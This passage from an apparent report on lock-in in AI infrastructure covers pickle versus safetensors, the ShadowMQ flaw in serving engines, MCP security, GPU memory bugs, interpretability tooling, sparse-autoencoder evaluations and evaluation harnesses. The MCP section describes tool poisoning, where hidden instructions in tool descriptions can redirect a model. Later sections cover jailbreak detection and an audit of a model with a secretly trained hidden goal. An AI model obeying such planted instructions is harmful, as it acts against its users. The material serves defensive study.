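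The sale will make Hugging Face's ownership less balanced. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia confirms $12.9B acquisition of AI hosting platform Hugging Face* (2026) notes that AMD, Intel and Qualcomm all invested in the company's last funding round. They will receive part of the price and lose their stakes. But Nvidia profits when people run open models, so it has little reason to make the Hub unpleasant to use. Researchers could check for bias toward Nvidia by comparing how long new models take to work on AMD's chips before and after the sale.

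### Pickle and safetensors

Much of the early material on the Hugging Face Hub had a security problem that predated Hugging Face. Python includes a tool called pickle, which saves almost any object to a file and rebuilds it later. PyTorch adopted pickle for saving weights because it was already in Python and took one line of code.

A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, and some of those instructions can call functions, so opening a stranger's file can run code the stranger chose. This risk follows from pickle's ability to rebuild objects of any type and is not a bug. Python's documentation has long warned people to open only files they trust.

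The risk was small when researchers mostly exchanged files with colleagues, but it grew when they began downloading models from strangers. In February 2024 the security company JFrog reported finding about a hundred models on the Hub that would run harmful code, though some were probably security researchers' tests.

Model weights need almost none of pickle's flexibility, because they are tables of numbers. Hugging Face designed a simpler format, safetensors, to store them. A safetensors file begins with a header that lists each table's name, shape and position. The numbers follow, and the file contains no instructions to run. In 2023 the security firm Trail of Bits examined the software that reads these files and found no flaw that would let a file run code.

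Safetensors also loads faster, because a program can read one table without processing the whole file. If four chips share a 16 GB model, each can read only its own 4 GB. This probably helped adoption a good deal, because even users who cared nothing about security gained by switching, which isn't true of most safety measures. The change was also gradual, because the Transformers library could load both formats.

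By the mid-2020s, the unsafe pickle format was no longer the obvious choice for a new model, but it was still common. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) describes safetensors as the default format on the Hub, "used by tens of thousands of models". That phrase is presumably loose, since taken literally it would cover at most about 3 percent of the Hub's 3 million models. Andreas Kellas and colleagues found in *PickleBall* (2025) that 44.9 percent of popular models on the Hub still used pickle.

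In April 2026 Hugging Face gave the safetensors trademark and code to the Linux Foundation, so Nvidia will not own them. Two Hugging Face employees still lead the project day to day, and they are working with PyTorch's developers on using safetensors inside PyTorch.

PyTorch's developers had meanwhile tried to make pickle safer by adding an optional mode in 2022 that accepts only the few instructions needed to rebuild weights. A security researcher, Ji'an Zhou, found that a specially made file could still run code in this mode, so people who had turned it on were exposed even though they had good reason to think they were safe. PyTorch published a warning in April 2025, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10.

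Version 2.6, released in January 2025, already contained the fix and made the restricted mode the default, 27 months after the mode first appeared. The developers had known about the danger all along, but they kept the unsafe default because a stricter one would have stopped some programs from opening their old files. Kellas and colleagues found that 15 percent of the pickle models they studied could not load under restrictive rules.

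The mistake still appears in new programs. On 30 November 2026, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-140281* (2026) recorded a flaw of the same general class in GPT-SoVITS, a program that imitates voices and rebuilds objects from untrusted data. The flaw had a severity score of 9.2, and nobody was known to have exploited it.

### Copied code in serving engines

Serving engines also use pickle for the messages their processes send each other, sometimes between machines. Many engines send these messages with ZeroMQ, a messaging library whose Python version has a convenient function that unpickles whatever it receives. This is harmless if only the engine's own processes can send messages, but outsiders who can reach the connection may be able to run their own code on the machine.

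Oligo Security, a company that sells software for detecting such attacks, first noticed the pattern in Meta's Llama Stack in 2024. Its researchers then found nearly identical code in other projects and named the pattern ShadowMQ. The details below are as of November 2025, when The Hacker News (2025) covered their full report.

| Project | Developer | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Stack | Meta | Replaced pickle with a plain data format, October 2024 |
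| vLLM | Open-source project | Made a newer engine without the flaw the default, May 2025 |
| TensorRT-LLM | Nvidia | Added a check on who sent each message, May 2025 |
| Max Server | Modular | Replaced pickle with a plain data format, June 2025 |
| SGLang | Open-source project | Incomplete repairs |
| Sarathi-Serve | Microsoft researchers | No repair |

The flawed file in SGLang began with the words "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular's developers borrowed from both vLLM and SGLang. The Hacker News traces the problem to Meta's code, but Oligo Security gives specific evidence of copying only for SGLang and Modular. Programmers on the other projects may have chosen the same convenient function independently.

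One fix to a shared library can protect everyone who uses it, but when ten projects copy a file instead, each has to find the problem and fix its own copy. Modular's fix came eight months after Meta's, and five months later two projects still had no complete fix.

Even a repaired project may leave some users exposed. DigiconAsia pointed out that vLLM's older engine remained vulnerable. The developers removed it from new releases in October 2025, but this didn't help anyone who kept running an old release.

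ShadowMQ was a case of path dependence with very little lock-in. Modular could replace pickle quickly, and the safer formats were free. The flaw lasted because people hadn't noticed it, and because developers who prioritized speed had copied working code without checking every part. It isn't clear how many operators were in real danger. Oligo Security found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the internet, but only some clearly belonged to AI servers.

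### The Model Context Protocol

A protocol is harder to change than a file, because the programs on both sides of a connection have to use the same one. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 as a common way to connect AI applications to tools such as databases, calendars and code repositories. Each tool has a small program, an MCP server, which lists the tool's functions for the application and carries out the application's requests. OpenAI and Google announced support in the spring of 2025, and MCP became the usual standard within months.

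The first version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) had no standard way for a server to check who was connecting. That made some sense when most servers ran on the user's own computer, but people soon put them on the internet. In July 2025 the security company Knostic found 1,862 MCP servers that anyone online could reach. Its researchers checked 119 by hand, and all listed their tools without requiring a login. Exposing a list of tools is less serious than letting anyone use them, but the result shows how many people had relied on the default.

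Anthropic and other contributors changed the design fairly quickly. In March 2025 they added authorization through OAuth, which lets a person give one website limited access to an account on another by issuing it a temporary pass called a token. In June 2025 they also required applications to state which server each token was for, so that a dishonest server could not use it elsewhere. But authorization remained optional, and a server built on the first version did not gain it automatically.

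In April 2025, the company Invariant Labs described another problem, which it called tool poisoning. An application passes each tool's description to the language model as text. If the description contains hidden instructions, the model may follow them, because it can't reliably tell a description from a command. Login checks don't prevent this, since a server with a valid login can still supply such a description. The MCP specification says developers should treat descriptions from untrusted servers with suspicion and get the user's consent before a tool acts, but it also says that a protocol can't enforce this.

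MCP's first big revision came only four months after its release, while most servers were new and their developers were still working on them. Collingridge's advice to correct mistakes early seems to have worked reasonably well for authorization. Tool poisoning is harder to fix because it comes from the way language models read text, and any protocol that describes tools in words would have the same problem.

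### Memory errors in GPU code

The frameworks and engines run on CUDA, which inherited a problem from C++. The language doesn't check whether a program is reading or writing past the end of an array. Suppose a kernel has to process 1,000 numbers with threads in groups of 256. It needs four groups, or 1,024 threads, so 24 threads have no number to work on. If the programmer forgets to add a check that stops those threads, they will read or overwrite whatever comes next in memory.

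On an ordinary processor, such a mistake often crashes the program, which at least reveals it. GPUs have weaker error reporting, so the kernel may carry on with wrong data, as *CuFuzz* (Singh, Na and colleagues, 2026) explains. To get round this, *CuFuzz* translates CUDA programs into programs for ordinary processors and runs them on large numbers of random inputs. This revealed 122 separate problems in widely used benchmark programs: 67 hangs, 40 crashes in the code that runs on the main processor, and only 15 crashes in the kernels. The paper counts all 122 as security vulnerabilities, although a hang is usually a nuisance and not a way in for an attacker.

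Random testing can find errors but can't show that none are left. In November 2026, *KernelArmor* (Chatterjee, Ibn Zaid and colleagues, 2026), a paper mostly by Nvidia researchers, described a system that tries to prove there are none. A language model adds notes to a kernel that state which memory each thread may use and when. A separate program confirms that the model changed nothing except the notes. A conventional proof checker then tests whether the kernel follows the notes for every permitted input. If the proof fails, the language model tries again.

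A successful proof shows that the kernel never reads or writes memory that it shouldn't, and that its threads never interfere with one another by using the same memory at the wrong moment. The proof depends on stated assumptions about the inputs and on Nvidia's own libraries being correct. It does not show that the kernel computes the right answer.

Chatterjee and colleagues ran the system on 740 programs. It proved 84 safe, reported a possible bug in 582 (79 percent) and could not decide about 74. Most of the programs with possible bugs, 540 of the 582, came from one collection of machine-generated kernels. In a set of 28 carefully optimized programs, 25 passed.

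More than half of the reported problems were integer overflows, where a number becomes too large for the space the program gives it. One kernel multiplied two sizes to find a position in memory. With sizes of 65,536 and 32,768, the product is 2,147,483,648, one more than the largest value an ordinary 32-bit integer can hold. The result typically wraps round to a negative number, and the kernel uses the wrong memory location. Few users would choose sizes that large, so some of these bugs matter more to attackers than to ordinary users.

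To measure how much requiring a safety proof reduces speed, the team had an AI agent write and improve kernels for 11 tasks, with seven runs per task. In one version, the agent kept its fastest kernel that gave correct answers. In the other, it could keep a kernel only if KernelArmor had proved it safe. Across all 77 runs, the proven kernels achieved on average 99 percent of the speedup of the others. Without the proof requirement, only 12 of the 77 final kernels were provably safe, and none of the errors in the rest showed up at the sizes the benchmark tested.

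Performance varied around that average, with proven kernels about 10 percent slower on two tasks and 13 percent faster on another. The median check takes 12 minutes, and the median run takes almost an hour and a half. The experiment used single operations on one older GPU, and the system can't yet detect interference between separate kernels, so the results are weak evidence about whole serving engines.

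These results matter for switching chips because laboratories now rely on AI to write kernels for new hardware. If an agent checks its kernels only against known answers, as Anthropic's and AMD's projects mostly seem to, it may produce fast code with errors that appear only on unusual inputs. KernelArmor, the best tool for catching such errors, currently works on CUDA, the platform that least needs new kernels.

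### Whether wide use makes code safer

Defenders of shared code reasonably reply that a project with many users also has many people looking for its flaws, and can repair them for everyone at once. Suppose, for illustration, that five engines each serve a fifth of all users, and each has a 10 percent chance of a serious flaw in a given year. On average, 10 percent of users are affected. If everyone uses a single engine with the same 10 percent chance, the average is still 10 percent, but any serious flaw affects every user. The chance of that happening in a given year is 10 percent, compared with one in 100,000 for five engines whose flaws occur independently.

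If extra scrutiny halves the single engine's risk, the average falls to 5 percent and most users are better off sharing, though there is still a small chance that everything fails together. But ShadowMQ suggests that the five engines would not have been independent anyway. Developers who copy one another's code can end up with the worst combination, in which they share flaws as they would in a single codebase but repair them as slowly as several small projects.

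The evidence that scrutiny works is mixed. Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, has had more expert attention than any AI framework. Yet Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) describes a serious flaw in Linux's networking code that dated back to version 4.4, from early 2016. A researcher at Anthropic reported it in 2026, and the repair took four lines of code. The main Linux project released the repair in mid-October, but two major versions, Ubuntu and Red Hat, were still listed as vulnerable at the end of the month. It took about ten years for somebody to find the flaw, though wide use then led to a quick repair.

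PyTorch's developers closed more than 3,000 reported issues in one month of 2026, according to Simpson. A small project could not do that. But the figure is weaker evidence about security than it might seem, because the backlog concerned TorchScript, an older part of PyTorch that its developers have been retiring, and closing a report does not always mean fixing a fault.

Scrutiny also helps more with bugs than with bad designs. Pickle's own documentation warned that it was unsafe, but the change was delayed because it would break old files. Having more people read the code would not have made the change less disruptive. Safetensors did, by giving users a faster format that they could adopt one model at a time.

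AI is making flaws much cheaper to find. Hackaday reports that in October 2026 OpenAI ran an automated search of the Linux kernel that reproduced 1,700 bugs for about $1.2 million, or roughly $700 each. At that price, people, including attackers, can search obscure code as well as popular code. A project with paid maintainers can respond to a sudden list of flaws, but one like Sarathi-Serve, which already had a known, unrepaired flaw, may have nobody to fix them.

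## How interpretability tools entrench methods and models

Researchers who look inside AI models rely on shared code as much as the engineers who run those models do. They mostly use a handful of open-source libraries to extract a model's activations, and a model that these libraries don't support takes far more effort to study. Many researchers have also built their work around one method, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), but the evidence that it does what they hoped is much weaker than it seemed in 2024.

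### Reading and changing activations

Suppose a researcher wants to find where a model holds the information that a sentence is about France. She picks GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers and 768 numbers per token, and gives it the words "The capital of France is". With TransformerLens, one of the main libraries, a single command runs the model and returns its predictions and a labelled copy of its activations. She mostly wants the residual stream, the list of numbers for each token that every layer reads and adds to. With 768 numbers for each of five tokens at each of 12 layers, she gets 46,080 numbers.

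She can't tell from the numbers alone which of them matter for the answer, so she runs the model on "The capital of Italy is" and, at one layer, replaces the numbers for "Italy" with the ones she saved for "France". If the model now answers Paris, the information about the country passes through that token and layer on its way to the answer. Repeating this for every token and layer takes 60 short runs. Researchers call this method activation patching.

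She can also steer a model by pushing its activations in a chosen direction:

new activation = old activation + strength × direction

A researcher might find a direction for politeness by averaging the activations over polite texts and subtracting the average over rude ones. A linear probe also uses a direction, but only to read the activations. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. A high total means the text probably has the property the probe was trained to detect. Training a probe takes labelled examples and very little computation.

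### How libraries limit the choice of models

These experiments should work on any transformer, but each model's developers name its parts differently. In Hugging Face's code, for example, the stack of layers is `model.transformer.h` for GPT-2 and `model.model.layers` for Meta's Llama (Dumas, 2025, *nnterp*). A script written for one model therefore fails on the other.

TransformerLens originally solved this by rewriting every model design in its own code, with the same names throughout, so researchers could run one experiment on any model in the library. Manifund's *TransformerLens Bridge Funding*, a request for money to replace this system, describes how much work it took to write and check each new design by hand. TransformerLens' developers now acknowledge that any difference from the original code could also cause bugs. Support for new models fell behind, and version 2.0 covered only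 about two dozen model families. A researcher with a few months to finish a project therefore had a good reason to study an old model that the library supported.

NNsight, another library, runs Hugging Face's own code and lets researchers intervene in it. It works with any model that Hugging Face supports and gives exactly the same results as the original. But its users have to handle the inconsistent names and any changes Hugging Face makes. In version 4.54 of the Transformers library, the layers of Llama and Qwen models began to return their activations directly, instead of in a list whose first item was the activations. Code that still took the first item then got the activations of the first text in the batch. If the batch held only one text, the experiment could keep running without an error message. Dumas reports that the change caused silent bugs in many experiments.

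Dumas built nnterp as a thin layer over NNsight that gives the parts of every model the same names. When a researcher loads a model, nnterp checks that the activations have the expected shape, that each token's attention weights add up to one, and that changing an activation changes the output. These checks caught the Transformers 4.54 problem on the day that version was released. Dumas lists 26 types of model that work with nnterp, though four of them don't yet give access to attention weights. The number of model families is given as 16 in the abstract and 21 later in the paper. Dumas doesn't report detailed test scores, and describes the checks as sanity tests that could miss subtle bugs.

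nnterp's standard names favour one kind of model, in which every layer contains an attention step followed by a small network. All 26 model types on the list are transformers. A pure Mamba model doesn't fit the pattern because it has no attention.

TransformerLens has since given up its original design. From version 3.0 it wraps Hugging Face's code, much as NNsight does, and needs only a short adapter for each model architecture. The project now claims to support more than 9,000 models in over 50 families. According to TransformerLens' *Model Tables*, old experiments will keep working throughout the 3.x versions, and the next major version will drop the old system. A popular tool with years of code behind it was thus able to change its foundations without abandoning its existing users, which suggests that lock-in to any one interpretability library is fairly weak.

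Interpretability libraries have become more dependent on Hugging Face. When TransformerLens had its own copy of each model, a change in the Transformers library could not quietly alter its results. Now the same change can affect users of TransformerLens, NNsight and nnterp at once, though they can also notice and fix any problems together more easily.

### Attention weights and fast code

Attention weights are an obvious thing to study, but FlashAttention and similar kernels never store them. To read them, nnterp has to switch the model to "eager" attention, which is slower but writes out the full table of weights. TransformerLens does the same.

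The tables get large quickly. Each layer usually runs attention in many parallel copies, called heads, and every head has its own table. With 32 heads and a text of 8,000 tokens, one layer's tables take up 4.1 GB at two bytes per entry. Saving them for 32 layers would take 131 GB, more than an H100's memory. The residual stream activations for the same text take up only 66 MB per layer, at 4,096 numbers per token.

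Fast kernels may therefore have tilted research towards methods that need only the residual stream, such as probes and sparse autoencoders, and towards short texts when using other methods. This would be a small version of Hooker's hardware lottery, with research methods in place of model designs. However, this is only an inference from the methods' computing requirements, and researchers also turned away from attention weights because they can be misleading about what a model is doing.

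Serving engines bypass ordinary hooks when they run at full speed, and they used to be even harder to study. DMI's *Doing Internal-State Research on vLLM?*, by the makers of a tool for such research, counts dozens of requests for internal activations on vLLM's issue tracker. Researchers often had to patch the engine themselves or repeat their experiments in slower PyTorch code.

vLLM has since added a way to save activations from chosen layers to safetensors files. As DMI's *Beyond Hidden States* explains, the feature reuses the machinery for guessing several tokens ahead, and one of its documented uses is to train the small models that make those guesses. Interpretability researchers probably got this access partly because it also helps people who want more speed. It lets them read activations after the run but not change them during it.

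vLLM Hook, a plugin from IBM, can read and change both activations and attention while the vLLM inference engine runs. Another plugin, vLLM-Lens, supports probes and steering. In its developers' tests, it ran 8 to 44 times faster than existing tools on a single GPU, although they expect a planned version of NNsight to catch up. It also works with Inspect, a widely used evaluation harness, so a researcher can record a model's activations while testing its behaviour. It is less flexible, however, because anyone who wants a new kind of hook has to edit its source code. Researchers still give up some speed to inspect a model's internals, but much less than they did a few years ago.

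### How sparse autoencoders work

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes how a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. This makes it hard to interpret a model in the simplest way, by finding out what each neuron does. One explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction. Only a few features are active at once, so they rarely interfere with one another.

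A sparse autoencoder tries to recover these directions. It turns an activation x into a much longer list of feature strengths z, most of them zero, and then uses z to rebuild the activation as closely as it can:

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The function f sets weak features to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. In the standard version, training minimizes the average over many activations of

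‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The left-hand term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The right-hand term is the sum of the feature strengths multiplied by λ, which the researcher chooses to set how strongly training favours few, weak features. Later versions limit the number of active features in other ways.

For example, suppose an activation has only two numbers, (3, 4). Two features that point along the axes can rebuild it exactly with strengths 3 and 4, which add up to 7. A single feature in the direction (0.6, 0.8) can do the same with a strength of 5. If λ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.7 with two features and 0.5 with one. The autoencoder will therefore tend to learn a separate feature for activations like this one if they are common.

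Researchers hope that these features match concepts the model uses. A language model usually labels each feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. Researchers have found features for legal language and DNA sequences this way. But the formula rewards only accurate and compact descriptions of the activations, so researchers have to test whether features that score well are also meaningful.

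### The assets around them

By 2024 sparse autoencoders had become a main focus of interpretability research. Google DeepMind's interpretability team described its two main goals as scaling them to larger models and improving the basic science behind them. In July 2024 the company released Gemma Scope (Google DeepMind, 2024), a free collection of hundreds of sparse autoencoders for two of its open Gemma 2 models. The open-source library SAELens gave other researchers a common way to train and load them. The website Neuronpedia let anyone look up a feature and see which texts activated it.

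These assets create an indirect network effect. A student who wants to study sparse autoencoders can start on Gemma in an afternoon, but on another model she may have to train and label her own. Her results on Gemma then give the next student a reason to use it. Google DeepMind also gains, because outsiders do free research on its models.

Training a few autoencoders is not very expensive, however. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained theirs in about 12 hours each on a single Nvidia A100 for *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. At that rate, training one for each of the 26 layers of the smaller Gemma 2 model would take about 312 hours and cost roughly $600, assuming $2 an hour. But storing the activations of a large model is expensive. A model with 60 layers and 5,000 numbers per token in each produces 600 KB of activations for every token, so recording them for a billion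 tokens takes 600 terabytes.

The autoencoders also go out of date. An autoencoder for Gemma 2 doesn't work on Gemma 3, whose activations have a different meaning and often a different length. Mainly the code, the website and people's skills carry over to the next model, which limits how strongly any one collection of autoencoders can lock researchers in.

### Comparisons with simple probes

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, the team that had made Gemma Scope, published disappointing results from a practical test. The task was to detect harmful intent in users' requests to a Gemma 2 model, including requests that used tricks to get past its safeguards (jailbreaks). They trained detectors on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 others from different datasets, with jailbreaks that had not appeared in training. They expected sparse autoencoders to do well on the unfamiliar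 examples, because a detector based on a few meaningful features should be less likely to rely on coincidental patterns in the training data.

An ordinary linear probe detected harmful requests better than sparse autoencoder (SAE) features did. On unfamiliar examples, the probe had a 99.9% chance of ranking a random harmful request above a random harmless one. No single SAE feature could separate even the training examples well. A combination of about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on unfamiliar examples. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

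Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstructions instead of the original activations. Its score on unfamiliar examples fell by about 0.05, as wrong rankings rose from roughly one in a thousand to one in twenty. The autoencoder had therefore discarded some of the model's information about harmful intent. This means that finding no signs of danger in an autoencoder's features doesn't show that the model has none.

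The team pointed out that the comparison was not entirely fair to the autoencoders. Their features had revealed that the harmless training examples included questions, while the harmful ones were all instructions. The team removed such differences before training the probe, which might otherwise have learned to detect question marks. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simpler methods could uncover similar faults in a dataset, and that simple baselines generally matched or beat autoencoders at detecting concepts.

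Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) also did poorly at steering models. In AxBench, a benchmark that Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues published in January 2025, asking for a concept in the prompt worked better than adding the matching SAE feature to the activations. Smith and colleagues considered no single negative result decisive, but they worried that anyone had found so few clear successes after so much work. They stopped giving priority to fundamental research on SAEs and suspected that the field as a whole had "over-invested" in them.

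### Tests against random features

A method can fail a practical test because the task doesn't suit it. Korznikov and colleagues ran a more basic test of whether sparse autoencoders find the right features when those features are known in advance. They made artificial activations, each a list of 100 numbers, by adding together about 20 of 3,200 known features, and set each autoencoder to learn exactly 3,200 features.

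When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four types of autoencoder reproduced about 71 percent of the variation in the activations. TopK autoencoders recovered 43 percent of the true features, and the other three types recovered 7 to 9 percent. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common ones. Safety auditors may need to find very rare features, such as a response to a secret trigger.

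Nobody knows the true features of real activations, so the team compared trained autoencoders with three partly random versions. The first had random feature directions that stayed fixed. In the second, the part that determines when each feature is active was random. The third started with random directions, and training could move each of them only a limited distance. The table shows results for a Gemma 2 model.

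| Test | Trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation reproduced | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability, scored by a language model | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting concepts with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making precise changes to the model's output | 0.72 | 0.73 |

If an autoencoder with random parts scores nearly as well as a trained one, a high score can't show that training found the model's real features. But the baselines were only partly random, since each fixed one part and trained the rest. Even the version with limited movement allowed substantial change, because a direction can keep a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point and still reach a similarity of 0.6 to a direction perpendicular to it. Two random directions in this 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that the scores are a poor test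 of whether autoencoders find real features, but weaker evidence that the autoencoders fail to find them.

Heap and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem in an experiment where sparse autoencoders seemed to produce features as interpretable from a language model with random weights as from a trained one. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, the blogger agarriga thinks the main fault lies with the automatic labelling, which should improve as language models write more specific descriptions. If so, earlier high scores for interpretability were also weak evidence.

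In October 2026, three of the same researchers built a small language model with known features (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026, *Sparse Transformer*). They trained the five-layer model on children's stories and forced each layer to use only 8 of its 8,192 neurons for any token. The output of each layer's small network was therefore exactly what a sparse autoencoder assumes, a sum of a few vectors from a fixed set. Most of the neurons they examined had one clear meaning, such as words for loud noises.

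An autoencoder matched the true vectors with an average score of 0.465, where 1 is a perfect match. That is better than the roughly 0.24 expected from 8,192 random directions in the model's 256 dimensions, but still a poor match under ideal conditions. A transcoder did much better, with 0.709. It is similar to a sparse autoencoder but predicts the output of a small network within the model from that network's input. It has to reproduce the calculation and not only the result, which probably rules out many convenient but wrong answers.

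This experiment used a tiny model and doesn't independently confirm the earlier one, because the two teams overlap. Still, it identifies a specific alternative, the transcoder, which researchers could switch to with little effort because it uses similar code and data.

### Why researchers still use them

Google DeepMind's change of direction is good evidence against strong lock-in. Its team had invested heavily in sparse autoencoders and staked some of its reputation on them, yet it shifted its priorities only eight months after releasing Gemma Scope. Switching was easier because the alternatives required few resources. A linear probe, for example, needs a few thousand labelled examples and none of the shared assets.

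Nine months later Google DeepMind released a far larger collection, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), which covers every size of Gemma 3, up to 27 billion parameters. The team stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters to make it. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says the team still gives fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a low priority but hopes the collection will be useful to others.

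Gemma 3 came out in March 2025, the same month as the negative results, so most of the spending on the new collection probably came afterwards. That makes it hard to explain the collection as a team finishing work it had already paid for. The team may have thought the method was worth supplying to other people even if it wasn't the best use of its own researchers' time. It also added transcoders for every layer, which look more promising after the Sparse Transformer experiment. But the collection's autoencoders combine elements of JumpReLU and Matryoshka, two of the types that recovered less than 10 percent of the artificial features.

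The release strengthens the network effects. ARENA, a course that trains people for AI safety research, planned to switch its exercises from the old collection to the new one. Neuronpedia's *Gemma-3-12B* page offers the new features alongside tools for steering and for tracing how features affect one another. A newcomer's choice of sparse autoencoders is weaker evidence that the method is useful if their course taught it with ready-made exercises, much as typing schools taught QWERTY.

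But Neuronpedia also offers results found without sparse autoencoders, such as the Assistant Axis, a direction in a model's activations that tracks how closely the model keeps to its usual assistant character. New methods can therefore be added to the site, although they start with fewer ready-made results.

The best argument for continuing to use sparse autoencoders is that they can find things nobody was looking for. To build a probe for harmful intent, someone must first think of harmful intent and collect examples of it. An autoencoder produces thousands of features without labels, and an auditor can browse those that respond to strange behaviour. Smith and colleagues still saw promise in this exploratory debugging. Google DeepMind credits the first Gemma Scope with supporting research on models' false statements, secrets stored in models, and safer training.

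In an experiment that Anthropic published in March 2025, four teams tried to discover a goal that researchers had secretly trained into a model. Three succeeded, using sparse autoencoders among other tools. Those teams could also search the training data, so the result doesn't show that they needed the autoencoders. A better test would give some teams sparse autoencoders and others an equally convenient set of simpler tools, and compare how many hidden goals each group found.

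All three explanations for the method's persistence are probably partly true, but sunk cost seems the least important. Ready-made collections make the method easy to start using, and it is useful for exploration, where probes are a poor substitute. Neither fact justifies treating the features as a complete account of what a model has learned.

Even useful research takes up people and computers that could have done other work. In the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), including Sara Hooker, warn that too much investment in this kind of interpretability could leave AI systems less safe overall if it draws resources from other protections. They note that training one elaborate type of transcoder for a model with 9 billion parameters can already take thousands of GPU-hours. They recommend that funders first estimate how much safety a large project would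 add compared with other uses of the money, and argue for spreading investment across several approaches.

That advice is sound but hard to follow. Barez and colleagues don't estimate whether the field has overspent, or by how much, and a fair comparison would need a measure of safety that works for both an autoencoder and, say, a better test of a model's behaviour. The Smith team's approach is a practical substitute. The team chose a task that mattered in its own right, compared the favoured method with the simplest alternative, and changed its plans when the alternative performed better.

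### Methods beyond the standard transformer

A field that has tuned its methods to transformers could fall behind if developers move to other designs. Barez and colleagues find that researchers have developed and tested modern interpretability methods mainly on transformers that generate one token at a time. Researchers who study state-space models such as Mamba face new questions, including how a fixed-size state stores information and how to trace one update's effect through all later updates.

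Some methods developed for transformers carry over well to other architectures. Mamba's layers also read from and add to a residual stream, so a researcher can train a probe or add a steering direction in the usual way. Gonçalo Paulo and colleagues tried steering and the tuned lens, which reads a model's developing prediction at each layer, on Mamba and another recurrent model, RWKV. Most of the techniques they tested worked. Others have since adapted methods for editing a model's factual knowledge and for finding circuits, the groups of parts that together produce a behaviour. Barez and colleagues describe the success of such adaptations as varied.

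Methods that rely on attention weights take more work to adapt to Mamba-2. Because Mamba-2 is closely related to attention, a researcher can calculate how much each earlier token contributes to each output and use these values as a partial substitute for attention weights. The engine doesn't normally store these values, so the tool has to compute them separately.

Surprisingly little would be lost with sparse autoencoders in a switch from transformers to another architecture, because researchers already have to train new ones for each model, even when one transformer replaces another. But their knowledge of which features and circuits to expect would not carry over, and they would have to find out again how far the results can be trusted.

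Changes within transformers may be the more pressing difficulty, because developers have already made them. Many large models now send each token to a few experts out of many. If a researcher patches an activation in one layer, later layers may send the token to different experts, which makes it hard to separate the direct effect of the patch from the effect of changing experts. In MiniMax's M2, each layer has about 410 trillion possible combinations of experts. nnterp can load several models of this type, but Dumas lists access to the scores used to select experts as future work.

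## Evaluation tools and benchmarks that outlast their flaws

People who test a model only from outside rely on an evaluation harness rather than interpretability tools, and many organisations that test advanced models now use the same harness. They also share benchmarks, which are sets of test tasks. Some popular benchmarks had serious faults that went unreported for more than a year.

### Why evaluators share a harness

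If five organisations each write ten tests for their own harness, running all of one another's tests takes 200 conversions, because each of the 50 tests has to be adapted to four other harnesses. If they share a harness, no conversions are needed. Engineers who move between them also know the tools already, and when two organisations get different scores, their software is less likely to be the cause.

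The shared harness is usually Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, releases as open-source software. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, dropped its own framework for Inspect. *Apollo is adopting Inspect* gives three reasons: Apollo's needs overlapped with UK AISI's, Inspect had features Apollo's framework lacked, and Inspect's developers often answered complex questions within hours. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, built a platform called Vivaria in 2023 and has since moved to Inspect too.

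Ready-made tests add an indirect network effect. Manifund's *Inspect Evals* describes a maintained collection of benchmarks for Inspect, whose users include UK AISI, its American counterpart CAISI, and METR. Without this collection, they would often have to run old, unmaintained research code. *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard* (Black, Arbeid and colleagues) says that anyone who submits a test to UK AISI's suite for autonomous systems must build it with Inspect, the institute's own harness.

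Other harnesses stay in use despite their faults. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, uses one called Harbor for a coding benchmark. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes how CAIS staff repaired faults in Harbor, then checked their set-up by reproducing scores OpenAI had reported.

### METR's move from Vivaria

METR reports a model's ability as a time horizon, the length of task at which the model succeeds about half the time. It measures task length by how long a skilled person would take. METR (2026) ran five models on the same tasks in both the old and new harnesses to see whether the new one changed its results.

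| Model | Time horizon in Vivaria (minutes) | Time horizon in Inspect (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 |

GPT-4o and o3 did better in Vivaria by more than chance would explain. METR thinks they were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold, meaning the prompts and the program loop through which a model uses its tools. The larger gap for Claude Sonnet 4.5 could be noise. On an enlarged set of tasks, three models got almost the same time horizons in both harnesses, so the move had little effect on METR's measurements of recent models.

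METR had published time horizons for 33 models but re-estimated only 14 when it changed its harness and tasks. Some of the others were no longer available to the public, some would have needed major changes to the way they call tools, and some had been too weak at release to affect the trend. METR's long-run trend therefore combines old measurements with new ones. Most of the work of switching tools can be done later, but nobody outside a company can retest a model that the company has withdrawn.

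### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

A harness can make far more difference than it did for METR. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small two-dimensional games with no instructions, so the player must work out the rules and the goal. The score depends partly on how few actions the player needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, gives the model's results in two harnesses. Reasoning effort is a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts.

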